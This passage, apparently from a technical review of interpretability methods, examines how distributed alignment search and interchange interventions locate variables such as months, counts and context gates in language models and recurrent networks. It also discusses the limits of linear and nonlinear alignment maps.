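The other revision concerns language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models store numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add with the clock algorithm. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B use a separate circle for each decimal digit. These models also arrange months in a circle, but at least one of them does not answer questions about months by rotating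 that circle.

### Month arithmetic in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces how the 32-layer language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The researchers used three cyclic tasks (months, weekdays and 24-hour time) and plain addition of numbers from 1 to 100. The algorithm they tested has a starting value (August), an offset (six) and a result (February). They ran DAS separately for each variable on the vector at the prompt's last token, after the attention block and after the MLP in every layer. If the base prompt is "two months after April" and the source prompt is "six months after October", replacing only the starting month should make the model answer December.

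Each search used 3,584 pairs of prompts and was scored on 512 other pairs, so these scores don't have the weakness of the BERT scores measured on training data. The best results at layer 18 are below, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% (8) | 97.5% (8) | 85.2% (8) |
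| Weekdays | 98.7% (8) | 98.5% (8) | 98.3% (8) |
| Hours | 94.0% (16) | 95.6% (14) | 94.3% (16) |
| Addition | 61.7% (16) | 63.8% (15) | 96.6% (16) |

For the three cyclic tasks, IIA for the two arguments averages 96% just before the MLP. The paper's main text reports over 95% for each argument there and 100% for the result after layer 18, slightly above the figures in its appendix. Immediately after the MLP, IIA for the starting month falls by about 80 points, to near the 8% expected from guessing.

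The window for changing the two arguments separately is short. The offset reaches the last token around layer 15, where replacing the whole vector changed the offset and gave the predicted weekday 81% of the time. The starting value seems to arrive only with the attention block of layer 18. The offset is already there by then, so replacing the whole vector can't change the starting value alone. The MLP of the same layer then combines the two.

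The month can still be present in the layer after the MLP, despite the drop. In a transformer, an MLP adds its output to the vector it received, so the contributions of both arguments remain unless that output happens to cancel them. As in the layer $(a, b, ab)$, a probe may still detect a variable whose replacement no longer changes the answer. The proof that no linear replacement could work in that layer doesn't apply here, because 13 more layers follow. The drop marks the point where the rest of the model stops using the separate arguments to produce its answer.

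The scores before the MLP are surprisingly high for subspaces that only carry over the month. The researchers sampled their pairs from prompts that Llama answers correctly, but a replacement can combine two such prompts into a question that Llama gets wrong. On the months task, Llama is right on every prompt whose sum is at most 12, on 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24, and on 31% of those above 24. If the errors are spread evenly within each range, it would answer about 73% of the recombined questions correctly. Exact replacement of the month would reproduce the model's own vector for the new question, along with its errors, so the score should be near 73%. The description of the experiment doesn't mention excluding questions that Llama gets wrong. If the test set included them, the subspaces that DAS found do more than carry over a month, and sometimes push the model to a correct answer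 that it wouldn't reach by itself.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. Its errors suggest that it isn't rotating a circle of months, on which four months after January and four months after November would be equally easy. To test whether the model computes this sum, the researchers moved the result from a month prompt into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the sum before wrapping, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. Prompts with sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March, produced different numbers. Moving the result of a plain addition into a month prompt also worked, about as accurately as the model normally answers month prompts.

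To find the neurons responsible, the researchers looked for those in the layer 18 MLP whose output lies largely within the DAS subspace for the result. With a threshold chosen by eye, they found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the MLP. Nearly all the neurons that met the threshold for the cyclic tasks were among these 28. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, and from 81% to 37% on months with offsets up to 12. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced accuracy only to 86% on addition and 78% on months. In this second test, accuracy on addition fell mostly when both numbers were large, so the 28 may not include some neurons that matter for large sums.

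The neurons fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. These periods suit decimal numbers, and none of them is 12, 7 or 24. Each group writes its output to a circle with the same period. Goodfire, whose researchers led the study, describes this in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) as small sums done in parallel. For 6 + 8, the sum is 0 on the circle of period 2 and 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. Circles with long periods place neighbouring numbers close together, and those with short periods help to tell them apart. When the researchers set the two neurons of period 2 to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

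Neurons within a group form products in different ways. Llama's neurons compute $\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$, where $g$ and $u$ are weight vectors and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 have a "split" pattern, in which one weight vector responds mainly to the starting value and the other to the offset. In one of them, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. In the other 11 neurons, both factors respond to both arguments. The expansion for a plain product suggests that the split pattern has an advantage, because a split neuron produces little besides the cross term. If both weighted sums contain both variables, the neuron also produces terms such as $(w\cdot\alpha)(v\cdot\alpha)$, which depend on one variable alone and do not appear in the trigonometric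 identity, so other neurons would have to cancel them.

The researchers also changed the sum directly by moving the layer's vector to another position on these circles. On average the answers moved as predicted, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. On some prompts the change largely failed. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". Later layers may compute part of the answer another way, or may also use information outside the circles.

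### Whether the two arguments share directions

The researchers trained each subspace separately, so the subspaces for the month and the offset could overlap. They measured overlap by the average cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. The average cosine is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Just before the MLP of layer 18, this average is well above chance for both the starting value and the offset.

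According to the main text, the comparison is between subspaces for the same variable in different tasks, such as the offset in months and the offset in hours. Overlap between these subspaces supports the claim that the tasks share one addition mechanism, but it doesn't show that the two arguments overlap within a task. The paper doesn't report the angles between the subspaces for the starting month and the offset within a task.

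The split neurons give some indirect evidence about those angles. A neuron counts as split only if each of its two weight vectors overlaps at least 50% more with one argument's subspace than with the other's. If the two subspaces were the same, the overlaps would be equal. So the subspaces on the hours task differ, though they may still share some directions.

Both arguments can score highly even when their subspaces share such directions. Suppose a layer of three neurons holds $(a, b, c)$, where $c$ is the same on every prompt. A search for $a$ could return the first and third neurons, and a search for $b$ the second and third. Both subspaces would score 100%, because copying $c$ from one prompt to another changes nothing, but their average cosine would be 0.5.

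If every replacement were exact, the two subspaces could overlap only in this harmless way. DAS replaces an orthogonal projection, so the subspace for $a$ must be perpendicular to every contribution of $b$, and the subspace for $b$ to every contribution of $a$. A direction in both subspaces would therefore carry neither variable. But the scores are below 100%, and they depend only on the answer, so a shared direction could carry a little of each argument as long as the resulting errors rarely changed the output. Detecting this would require replacing both subspaces at once, each from its own source.

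Several things could make separately trained subspaces overlap, whether they belong to one variable in two tasks or to two variables in one task.

- The model may really use the same directions. This is the researchers' explanation for the overlap across tasks. Two arguments of one task could also share directions, since both are numbers and the model may write them in partly the same code.
- The subspaces may have dimensions to spare. The researchers tried every size up to 8 or 16 and kept the best, which was usually the largest. Any dimension that a variable doesn't need can point anywhere that does no damage.
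- The search starts from a restricted region. The initial directions all lie within the principal components that account for at least 90% of the variation in the training data, while the baseline for chance uses random subspaces of the whole layer. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.05. If both lay within the same 100 dimensions, it would be about 0.35, even if they had nothing else in common. Part of the overlap above chance may therefore come from the starting point. A fairer baseline would draw random subspaces from the same principal components.

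The first explanation may apply to the two arguments of plain addition, where IIA is only 62% and 64%. In that task, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers in both of their factors, and the researchers suggest that the arguments are more "fused". A lack of dimensions is a less likely cause, because the search could use 16 and a number on all six circles needs only 11 (one for the circle of period 2 and two for each of the other five). Timing may also contribute, because probes begin to detect the sum around layer 15, before the MLP that completes it. The form of the question may matter too. In "six months after August", one argument is a number and the other a month, and they reach the last token at different layers. In $a+b$, both are numbers in the same format and their order doesn't change the sum, so the model has less need to keep track of which is which, and the pizza algorithm is the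 extreme case of this.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar boundary for three-digit addition in the closely related Llama-3-8B. From about layer 17, the last token almost entirely controls the sum, and later attention is largely unnecessary. The directions that encode a digit of the sum also vary with the next-higher digit, so the result has its own interaction term. A replacement that sets the tens digit correctly when the hundreds digit is 3 may therefore work less well when the hundreds digit is 7.

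## Conditional dependence: when one variable decides how another is used

In Llama-3-8B, the direction that encodes one digit of a sum depends on the next-higher digit. Many algorithms contain this kind of dependence by design. A rule may give the answer $a$ when a condition $c$ holds and $b$ when it doesn't, or tell a counter to go up in one phase of a task and down in another. If $c$ is 1 or 0, the rule for choosing between $a$ and $b$ is

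$$f(a,b,c) = c\,a + (1-c)\,b.$$

The condition interacts with both options. For a fixed $b$, the two-by-two test on $c$ and $a$ gives 1, and for a fixed $a$, the test on $c$ and $b$ gives −1. The options don't interact with each other, because only one of them affects the output at a time. Writing the condition as $s = 2c-1$, which is +1 or −1, gives

$$f = \frac{a+b}{2} + s\,\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A network therefore has to compute only one product, the condition times the difference between the two options. When $b = -a$, the output is $sa$, which is the negation of exclusive-or. In the MoNLI task, for example, the presence of a negation determines whether the label matches or reverses the relation between two words. With more than two options, $c$ becomes a pointer to the value to use, and researchers have also trained networks on pointer tasks.

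### Late and early gates

When $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons are enough to make the choice:

$$\max(0,\,a+c-1) = c\,a, \qquad \max(0,\,b-c) = (1-c)\,b.$$

The output is the sum of these neurons. Suppose the layer before them holds $c$, $a$ and $b$ on one neuron each. That layer is additive, and a researcher can change any of the three variables alone. The choice happens later, so the layer comes before a late gate.

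The next layer holds only $(ca,\,(1-c)b)$. If $c = 1$ and $a = 0$, its vector is $(0,0)$ whether $b$ is 0 or 1. Copying $c = 0$ from another input should make the network output $b$, but the layer no longer contains $b$, so no replacement, linear or nonlinear, can give the right output for both values of $b$.

A network can also weaken the irrelevant option without erasing it. Let $a$ and $b$ be +1 or −1, and let the layer hold $(a,\,gb)$ when $c$ is 1 and $(ga,\,b)$ when $c$ is 0, with $g$ between 0 and 1. The sum of the two entries always has the same sign as the relevant option. The strength of each option depends on $c$, so the layer has an interaction term. A linear replacement still can't change $c$ alone. When $b = -a$, the network computes the product $sa$ from a weighted sum and a threshold, where $s$ is +1 if $c$ is 1 and −1 if $c$ is 0, so the proof for exclusive-or applies. Linear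 replacement has the same limit in any layer that comes just before a weighted sum and a threshold.

An early gate may change a variable's direction as well as its strength. If $a$ is a single number with an independent direction for each of $K$ values of $c$, it takes up $K$ dimensions instead of one. The contribution of $a$ alone uses one of these dimensions, and its interaction with $c$ uses the other $K-1$.

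### Selecting motion or colour

Neuroscientists have studied the two kinds of gate with a task that Mante and colleagues gave to monkeys in 2013. The monkey sees moving, coloured dots and, depending on a cue, must judge either their motion or their colour and ignore the other. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes the usual account of how a recurrent network does this. Motion and colour enter along the same directions in both contexts. The context changes the network's dynamics so that a "selection vector" lines up with the relevant input, and the network accumulates that input along a choice axis.

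Let $m$ and $k$ be the directions along which motion evidence $a$ and colour evidence $b$ enter, and let $w_c$ be the selection vector in context $c$. The contribution to the choice is

$$a\,(w_c\cdot m) + b\,(w_c\cdot k).$$

This equals the gating formula if $w_1\cdot m$ and $w_0\cdot k$ are 1 and the other two products are 0. But a network could produce the same four products by keeping $w$ fixed and changing $m$ and $k$ with the context, which would be an early gate. The choice depends only on the products, so behaviour can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

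Brain recordings haven't settled the matter either. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* describes a theoretical argument, developed alongside experiments on rats, that existing data cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the inputs. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted both kinds of model to recordings from monkeys and found that a model with context-dependent dynamics performed as well as one with subtle changes to the inputs.

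Researchers can inspect the layers of artificial networks directly, and they find both arrangements. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) examines recurrent networks that output the sign of the relevant input. Their activity lies on two curved surfaces, one for each context, and the networks discard differences in the irrelevant input. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "lazy" learning, which expands the inputs by random projections, from "rich" learning, which favours relevant features. One rich solution puts the two tasks on low-dimensional surfaces at right angles to each other.

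The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* illustrates the difference with a task about planting trees. In one garden, a tree's success depends on how leafy it is, and in the other, on how many branches it has. A lazy network's hidden layer keeps the full grid of leafiness and branchiness, while a rich network's compresses whichever feature doesn't matter in the current garden. The experimenters produced lazy or rich networks by changing the strength of the connections before training, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a researcher will find the irrelevant variable in a layer. If the compression is complete, the layer has no information about that variable for the network to use when the researcher switches the garden.

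### Counting up, then down

The counting task of Grant and colleagues also contains a condition. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token, then produces the same number of response tokens and an end marker. Count goes up by one for each demonstration token and down by one for each response token, and Phase records whether the trigger has appeared. The network should stop when Count is zero and Phase is "responding", so the stopping rule is a logical "and" of two conditions.

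In one version of the task, the demonstration and response tokens are different. The token determines whether to add or subtract, so the network doesn't need Phase to update Count. In another version, both phases use the same token, which adds 1 to Count before the trigger and subtracts 1 after it, so Phase determines how the network uses its input.

Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each version, leaving out the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 to check that the networks could generalize. They analysed the networks with over 99% accuracy, replacing one variable at a single step and letting the network continue. For instance, if the base has read one demonstration token, copying the "responding" phase from the source should make the network produce one response token and stop. An intervention succeeds only if every later token determined by the algorithm is correct.

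The table gives the IIA for this algorithm and for an alternative with two counters, one for demonstration tokens and one for responses. Each cell lists the scores for two variables, either Count and Phase or the two counters. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is another recurrent network with an additional memory state.

| Network and map | Count and Phase, different tokens | Count and Phase, shared token | Two counters, different tokens | Two counters, shared token |
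|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.48, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.40 |
| GRU, general linear | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.98 |
| LSTM, rotation | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.86, 0.80 |
| LSTM, general linear | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.97 |

With different tokens, a rotation separates Count and Phase well in both the gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks and the LSTMs. With a shared token, it fails in the GRUs but still reaches at least 0.95 in the LSTMs, so the conditional update doesn't by itself prevent orthogonal subspaces.

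Grant and colleagues plotted the activity of one GRU of each kind along its two most variable directions. With different tokens, the activity moves along a line as the network reads, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line, as one would expect if Count and Phase were at right angles. With a shared token, the activity jumps back to the start of the parallel line and moves along it in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the total number of tokens the network has to produce. Its position on that line therefore depends on the product of this speed and the number of responses so far, which is an interaction between the total and the number of responses.

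A general linear map still finds a usable Count in the shared-token GRUs, but not in a single dimension. When Grant and colleagues allowed the map only one dimension for Count, IIA was 0.68 with a shared token, compared with 0.94 with different tokens.

Two-layer transformers solve the task by recomputing the answer at each step, with each earlier token contributing +1 or −1, rather than by carrying a running count from token to token. IIA was between 80 and 98% for that contribution but only 11 to 13% for Count. A variable can thus be missing because the network uses a different algorithm, and then no choice of angle between subspaces would recover it.

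### Why non-orthogonal directions help

Grant and colleagues explain the advantage of general linear maps by writing the activation vector as a sum of contributions:

$$h = U_n z_n + U_p z_p + U_e z_e - b.$$

Here $z_n$ holds the coordinates for Count, $z_p$ those for Phase and $z_e$ everything else. The columns of each matrix $U$ are the directions in which the layer stores those coordinates, and $b$ is a constant vector. To read Count with an orthogonal projection, one multiplies by $U_n^{\top}$:

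$$U_n^{\top}(h+b) = U_n^{\top}U_n z_n + U_n^{\top}U_p z_p + U_n^{\top}U_e z_e.$$

If the map is a rotation, the last two terms are zero and the first is $z_n$. If the directions for Count and Phase are not at right angles, the middle term mixes Phase into the reading. A general linear map can subtract that term.

Even a small departure from a right angle can cause errors. Suppose each unit of Count has length 1 along one direction, and Phase is +5 or −5 along another direction at 80 degrees to it. The projection onto the Count direction then changes by $10\cos 80^\circ \approx 1.7$ when Phase changes. If the base and the source are in different phases, replacing the base's projection with the source's makes Count wrong by that amount, so the network produces the wrong number of tokens and the trial fails.

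This also somewhat supports the guess that wider GRUs score better under rotation because their subspaces are more likely to be orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.22 for 20 neurons and 0.09 for 128. But trained directions aren't random, and a wider network also let the researchers replace a larger subspace, since one of the sizes they tried was half the layer. Comparing the angles in the learned linear maps at different widths would help decide between these explanations. Width may also matter for the LSTMs, whose two states together contain twice as many numbers as a GRU's state with the same number of hidden units.

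### One network, two algorithms

General linear maps fit the two-counter algorithm almost as well, probably because Count is the difference between the two counters. If $D$ is the number of demonstration tokens and $R$ is the number of responses, a linear map can convert a layer that holds $D$ and $R$ into one that holds $D-R$ and $R$.

Going the other way takes more information, because $D-R$ alone doesn't determine $D$. But a faint trace of $R$ is enough. Suppose a layer holds

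$$h = (D-R,\;\varepsilon R) = D\,(1,0) + R\,(-1,\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small, and the rest of the network uses only the first coordinate. The directions for $D$ and $R$ are almost opposite, but for any nonzero $\varepsilon$ they are still separate. A linear map can recover both counters exactly and replace $D$ without changing $R$. The network then behaves just as the two-counter algorithm predicts, although it uses only their difference and ignores the trace of $R$.

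Something similar may be happening in the GRUs with different tokens. Under rotations, Count and Phase score around 0.95, while the two counters score less than 0.5. Under general linear maps, the gap shrinks to 0.99 for Count and Phase against 0.92 for the two counters.

The linear map doesn't fit every algorithm equally well. Grant and colleagues also tested an algorithm that always counts to 20 in the response phase and adjusts its step size to get there after the right number of tokens. With a general linear map, IIA for the algorithm's progress variable was 72% in a GRU trained with different tokens and 89% in one trained with a shared token. After $R$ responses, that variable is $20R/D$, which no linear map can calculate from $D$ and $R$ because linear maps can form sums and differences of variables but not ratios.

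### Removing motion or colour from a network

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, also compare rotations with general linear maps, but they remove subspaces instead of swapping them. They divide a layer into one subspace for each of two functions, plus a remainder. They define these subspaces by assigning whole neurons to each function, by using a rotation, or by using an invertible linear map with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. Each option includes the previous ones as special cases.

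To learn the division, they train a linear readout for each function on its own subspace. They then set one subspace to zero at every time step and measure how well the network still performs. A double dissociation means that removing either subspace harms mainly its own function. Their index for it is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \text{smaller intended drop} - \text{larger unintended drop}\big),$$

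where the drops are losses in accuracy.

In one experiment, they trained ten recurrent networks with 256 tanh neurons on Mante's task, which is to report either the motion or the colour of noisy inputs, depending on a context signal. Assigning whole neurons or using a rotation gave an index near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. With a general linear map, the index rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20 dimensions, then levelled off. It was 0.28 at 15 dimensions. The average accuracies from their experiments with linear maps were as follows.

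| Subspace removed | Motion decisions | Colour decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

An index of 0.28 is larger than it looks because guessing gives 50% accuracy, so reducing a decision to guessing lowers accuracy by only 37 points. Removing the motion subspace reduces motion decisions almost to guessing, while colour decisions lose just 4 points. The drop after removing the remainder shows that both decisions also depend on something outside the two subspaces.

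Single directions gave a very different result. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the directions that best predict the amount of motion and of colour. These directions were almost perpendicular and explained 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The angle between the directions that best predict two variables is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a rotation can separate what the network uses.

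The context axis predicted the context almost perfectly, but removing it made just as little difference. This may be because the network receives the context signal again at every time step. The experiment therefore tests whether motion and colour are separable from each other, but not whether a researcher can change the context alone.

### What ablation leaves open

We can't tell from a double dissociation whether a network uses a late or an early gate. The layers $(c, a, b)$ and $(ca,\,(1-c)b)$ from the ReLU example both produce one when $a$ is motion and $b$ is colour. In either layer, setting the neuron for $a$ to zero harms motion decisions and leaves colour decisions intact, and setting the neuron for $b$ to zero does the reverse. But in the later layer, we can't change $c$ alone.

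Swapping motion between contexts would distinguish the two layers. The swap takes the motion value from a trial in which the network was judging colour and inserts it into a trial in which it is judging motion. This works in the layer $(c, a, b)$, but in the later layer it always inserts zero, because the source trial has already lost its motion value. The subspaces that Saha and colleagues found could contain motion itself, or only the motion evidence that matters in the current context.

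Their controls also test whether a flexible enough linear map could separate anything. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretch space by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Training on shuffled motion and colour labels gave an index of 0.01. These results show that flexibility alone does not produce the dissociation, but they do not rule out a rival set of variables that are linear combinations of motion and colour, which is the difficulty in the counting networks.

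Saha and colleagues also trained networks on eleven tasks at once, with an input indicating the current task. Here the condition is the task, which determines what the network does with its stimuli. The researchers first compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with reporting the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that have nothing in common.

| Neurons in the network | Whole neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
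|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, many neurons specialise in one task, so even assigning whole neurons works. In the tanh networks, most neurons contribute to both tasks, and the division appears only after a change of coordinates. The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from the search, since every rotation is also an invertible linear map. These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.28 for motion and colour, because a random direction counts as correct only 20% of the time, so accuracy can fall further.

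The networks did not separate two tasks that share a computation. When one task was to report the stronger of two stimuli, and the other was to do the same while ignoring a second set of stimuli, the index never exceeded 0.05 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. The context determines which stimuli are compared, but both tasks use the same comparison, so removing the activity that supports it would harm both.

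### A switch between context and stored knowledge

A similar choice arises in large language models when a prompt contradicts what they learned in training. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them either to follow the statement or to ignore it. In the gating formula, $a$ is the answer from the prompt, $b$ is the answer from stored knowledge, and $c$ is the instruction.

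Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and looked for the layers that process each variable. At the last token, replacing the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from one kind of answer to the other. But the answer from the prompt remained unlikely at that token until after layer 24, and transferring either answer effectively also required replacing that layer's attention output. They hypothesize that the earlier layers encode the instruction and that later layers read it and load the matching answer, which would make this a late gate.

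To isolate the instruction, they learned a single direction $u$ in the vector after layer 16. The base and source in each training pair had the same statement and question and differed only in the instruction. The swap is therefore a weak test of separation, because replacing the whole vector would also give the predicted answer, as long as the switch takes place there. The swap would succeed even if $u$ carried some information about the question.

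A further experiment is more informative because it uses fixed numbers, which can't carry an answer over from another prompt. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate along $u$ to 6 for "follow the statement" and −6 for "use stored knowledge". The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. So one dimension is enough to set $c$ in most cases, while $a$ and $b$ come from the prompt and the model's stored knowledge as usual.

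The same direction works in related models that never had this fine-tuning. In the original instruction-following model, it gave 73% accuracy without examples, well above written instructions. In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, it also beat written instructions when the prompt included ten worked examples, but scored 0% without them. It was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Across these versions of Llama, accuracy with written instructions correlated at 0.91 with the distance between the two instructions along $u$. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

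The switch works best when the model can copy the answer from the prompt. If the prompt states that $(5+1)/2 = 7$, the model only has to repeat the 7, but if it states that $5+1 = 8$, the model has to use the 8 in a further calculation, which it does less reliably. Minder and colleagues located the two answers only by replacing whole attention outputs, so their experiments don't identify separate subspaces for them.

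## What a high score does and does not show

In the layer $(a, b, ab)$, where the output is the sign of the third coordinate, no linear replacement can change one variable alone. A nonlinear alignment map can make this change possible. The map from $(x, y, z)$ to $(x, y, z - xy)$ sends the layer to $(a, b, 0)$. Replacing the first coordinate gives $(a', b, 0)$, and the inverse map then adds the product of the first two coordinates to the third. The result, $(a', b, a'b)$, is the vector that the network produces on a real input, so every output is correct. Whether the two variables are separable in this layer therefore depends on which alignment maps a researcher allows.

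The inverse map, not the network, produces the new product $a'b$. A linear replacement can't produce it, because $h + P(h' - h)$ contains no term that multiplies a source value by a base value, so the network itself has to combine $a'$ with $b$ afterward.

### When every algorithm fits

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

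- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation vector in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then passes every interchange intervention under some invertible map. For example, the map can encode the whole input in each block of coordinates, so that after a swap the blocks identify both the base and the source. The inverse map can send that combination to any unused vector that leads to the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists.

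The second assumption fails in the second layer of the small exclusive-or network, where the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give the vector (1, 0), so no map applied to that layer can tell them apart. But Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost surely meet this assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision. A perfect score with unrestricted maps therefore means little more than that the layer still distinguishes the inputs.

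The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output. On the two-pairs equality task, these maps separated the two relations almost perfectly in all three layers. Only simpler maps gave the low scores in later layers that had suggested the network merged the relations. Those scores are therefore evidence of what linear maps can separate and don't show what information remains.

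The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA in the first layer of a network with random weights. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores. So the complexity of the simplest map that reaches a high score may be more informative than the best score.

Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size tested. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The IIA of rotations followed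 the model's accuracy much more closely, although it was sometimes higher.

The nonlinear map scored low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, so testing on unseen values catches at least some of these false matches. Testing on new combinations of familiar values is a weaker check, because the learned maps often generalise to such combinations.

### Should researchers limit the map?

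The best argument for linear maps is that they leave the multiplication, comparison or selection to the network. They can also give negative results, which unrestricted maps almost never do. The argument against them is that networks are nonlinear and need not store their variables in flat subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found variables stored in other ways, which a linear search could miss.

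Sutter and colleagues describe a "nonlinear representation dilemma". A restricted map may miss real variables, an unrestricted one finds variables everywhere, and there is no principled way to choose a point between them. The same problem came up in an earlier debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn the answer by itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They say the Pythia results incline them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify this formally.

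*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions of DAS that one team entered in the competition. One adds a tanh function when it mixes features from the base and source, and the other adds a small neural network as well. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on RAVEL, a benchmark for isolating the attributes of an entity, here a city's continent, country and language. Each cell gives the average IIA over layers and datasets, followed by the score in the best layer.

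| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75%, 83% | 58%, 64% | 63%, 70% |
| With tanh | 84%, 89% | 70%, 79% | 72%, 79% |
| With tanh and a small network | 83%, 89% | 70%, 78% | 72%, 79% |

The gains are large, but the added network doesn't improve on the tanh alone. Arad and colleagues say the more complex method applies its nonlinear step only during training. If the final test uses only the learned rotation, the improvement comes from a better search and doesn't show that Llama stores these attributes nonlinearly. Arad and colleagues also warn that more controls are needed to rule out the possibility that the method learned the variable instead of finding it.

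### DAS on random networks

A network with random weights is a useful control because it can't have learned the algorithm. In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues froze random networks that scored 50% on the equality task, kept the input at 16 numbers, and varied the width of the hidden layer. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA increased when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

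This supports their main result on equality, since the trained networks had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer. It is weaker support for results on language models, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. A wide random layer contains many functions of the input. One direction in it may happen to separate inputs with an equal left pair from the rest, while another happens to change the output, and a rotation can link the two. A high score in a wide layer should therefore be compared with the score of a random network of the same width.

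### Parasite features

The same thing can happen in trained networks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) add a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. An alignment map can still make it appear that gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

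Suppose the layer holds $(g, n)$, where $g$ is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one. The model writes "are" when $n$ is positive and "is" when it is negative. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), since both are singular. Suppose we then replace the component along the 45-degree line $g = n$, with "the man" as base and "the woman" as source. The difference between the vectors is (6, 0), and its projection onto the line is (3, 3). Adding this projection to the base gives (0, 2), so the model writes "The man are". The gender neuron still has no effect on the output, but the replacement has converted a difference in gender into a change in number.

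A parasite feature is a link of this kind between a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create one under fairly mild conditions. Suppose that the two groups of inputs are at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart along the separating direction, and differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ within each group. Along the steering direction, the output switches at $\pm\delta_{\text{steer}}$, natural vectors reach at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$ from zero, and each is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ from a threshold. A map that converts the first kind of difference into the second, enlarged by a factor $k$, has to meet two requirements:

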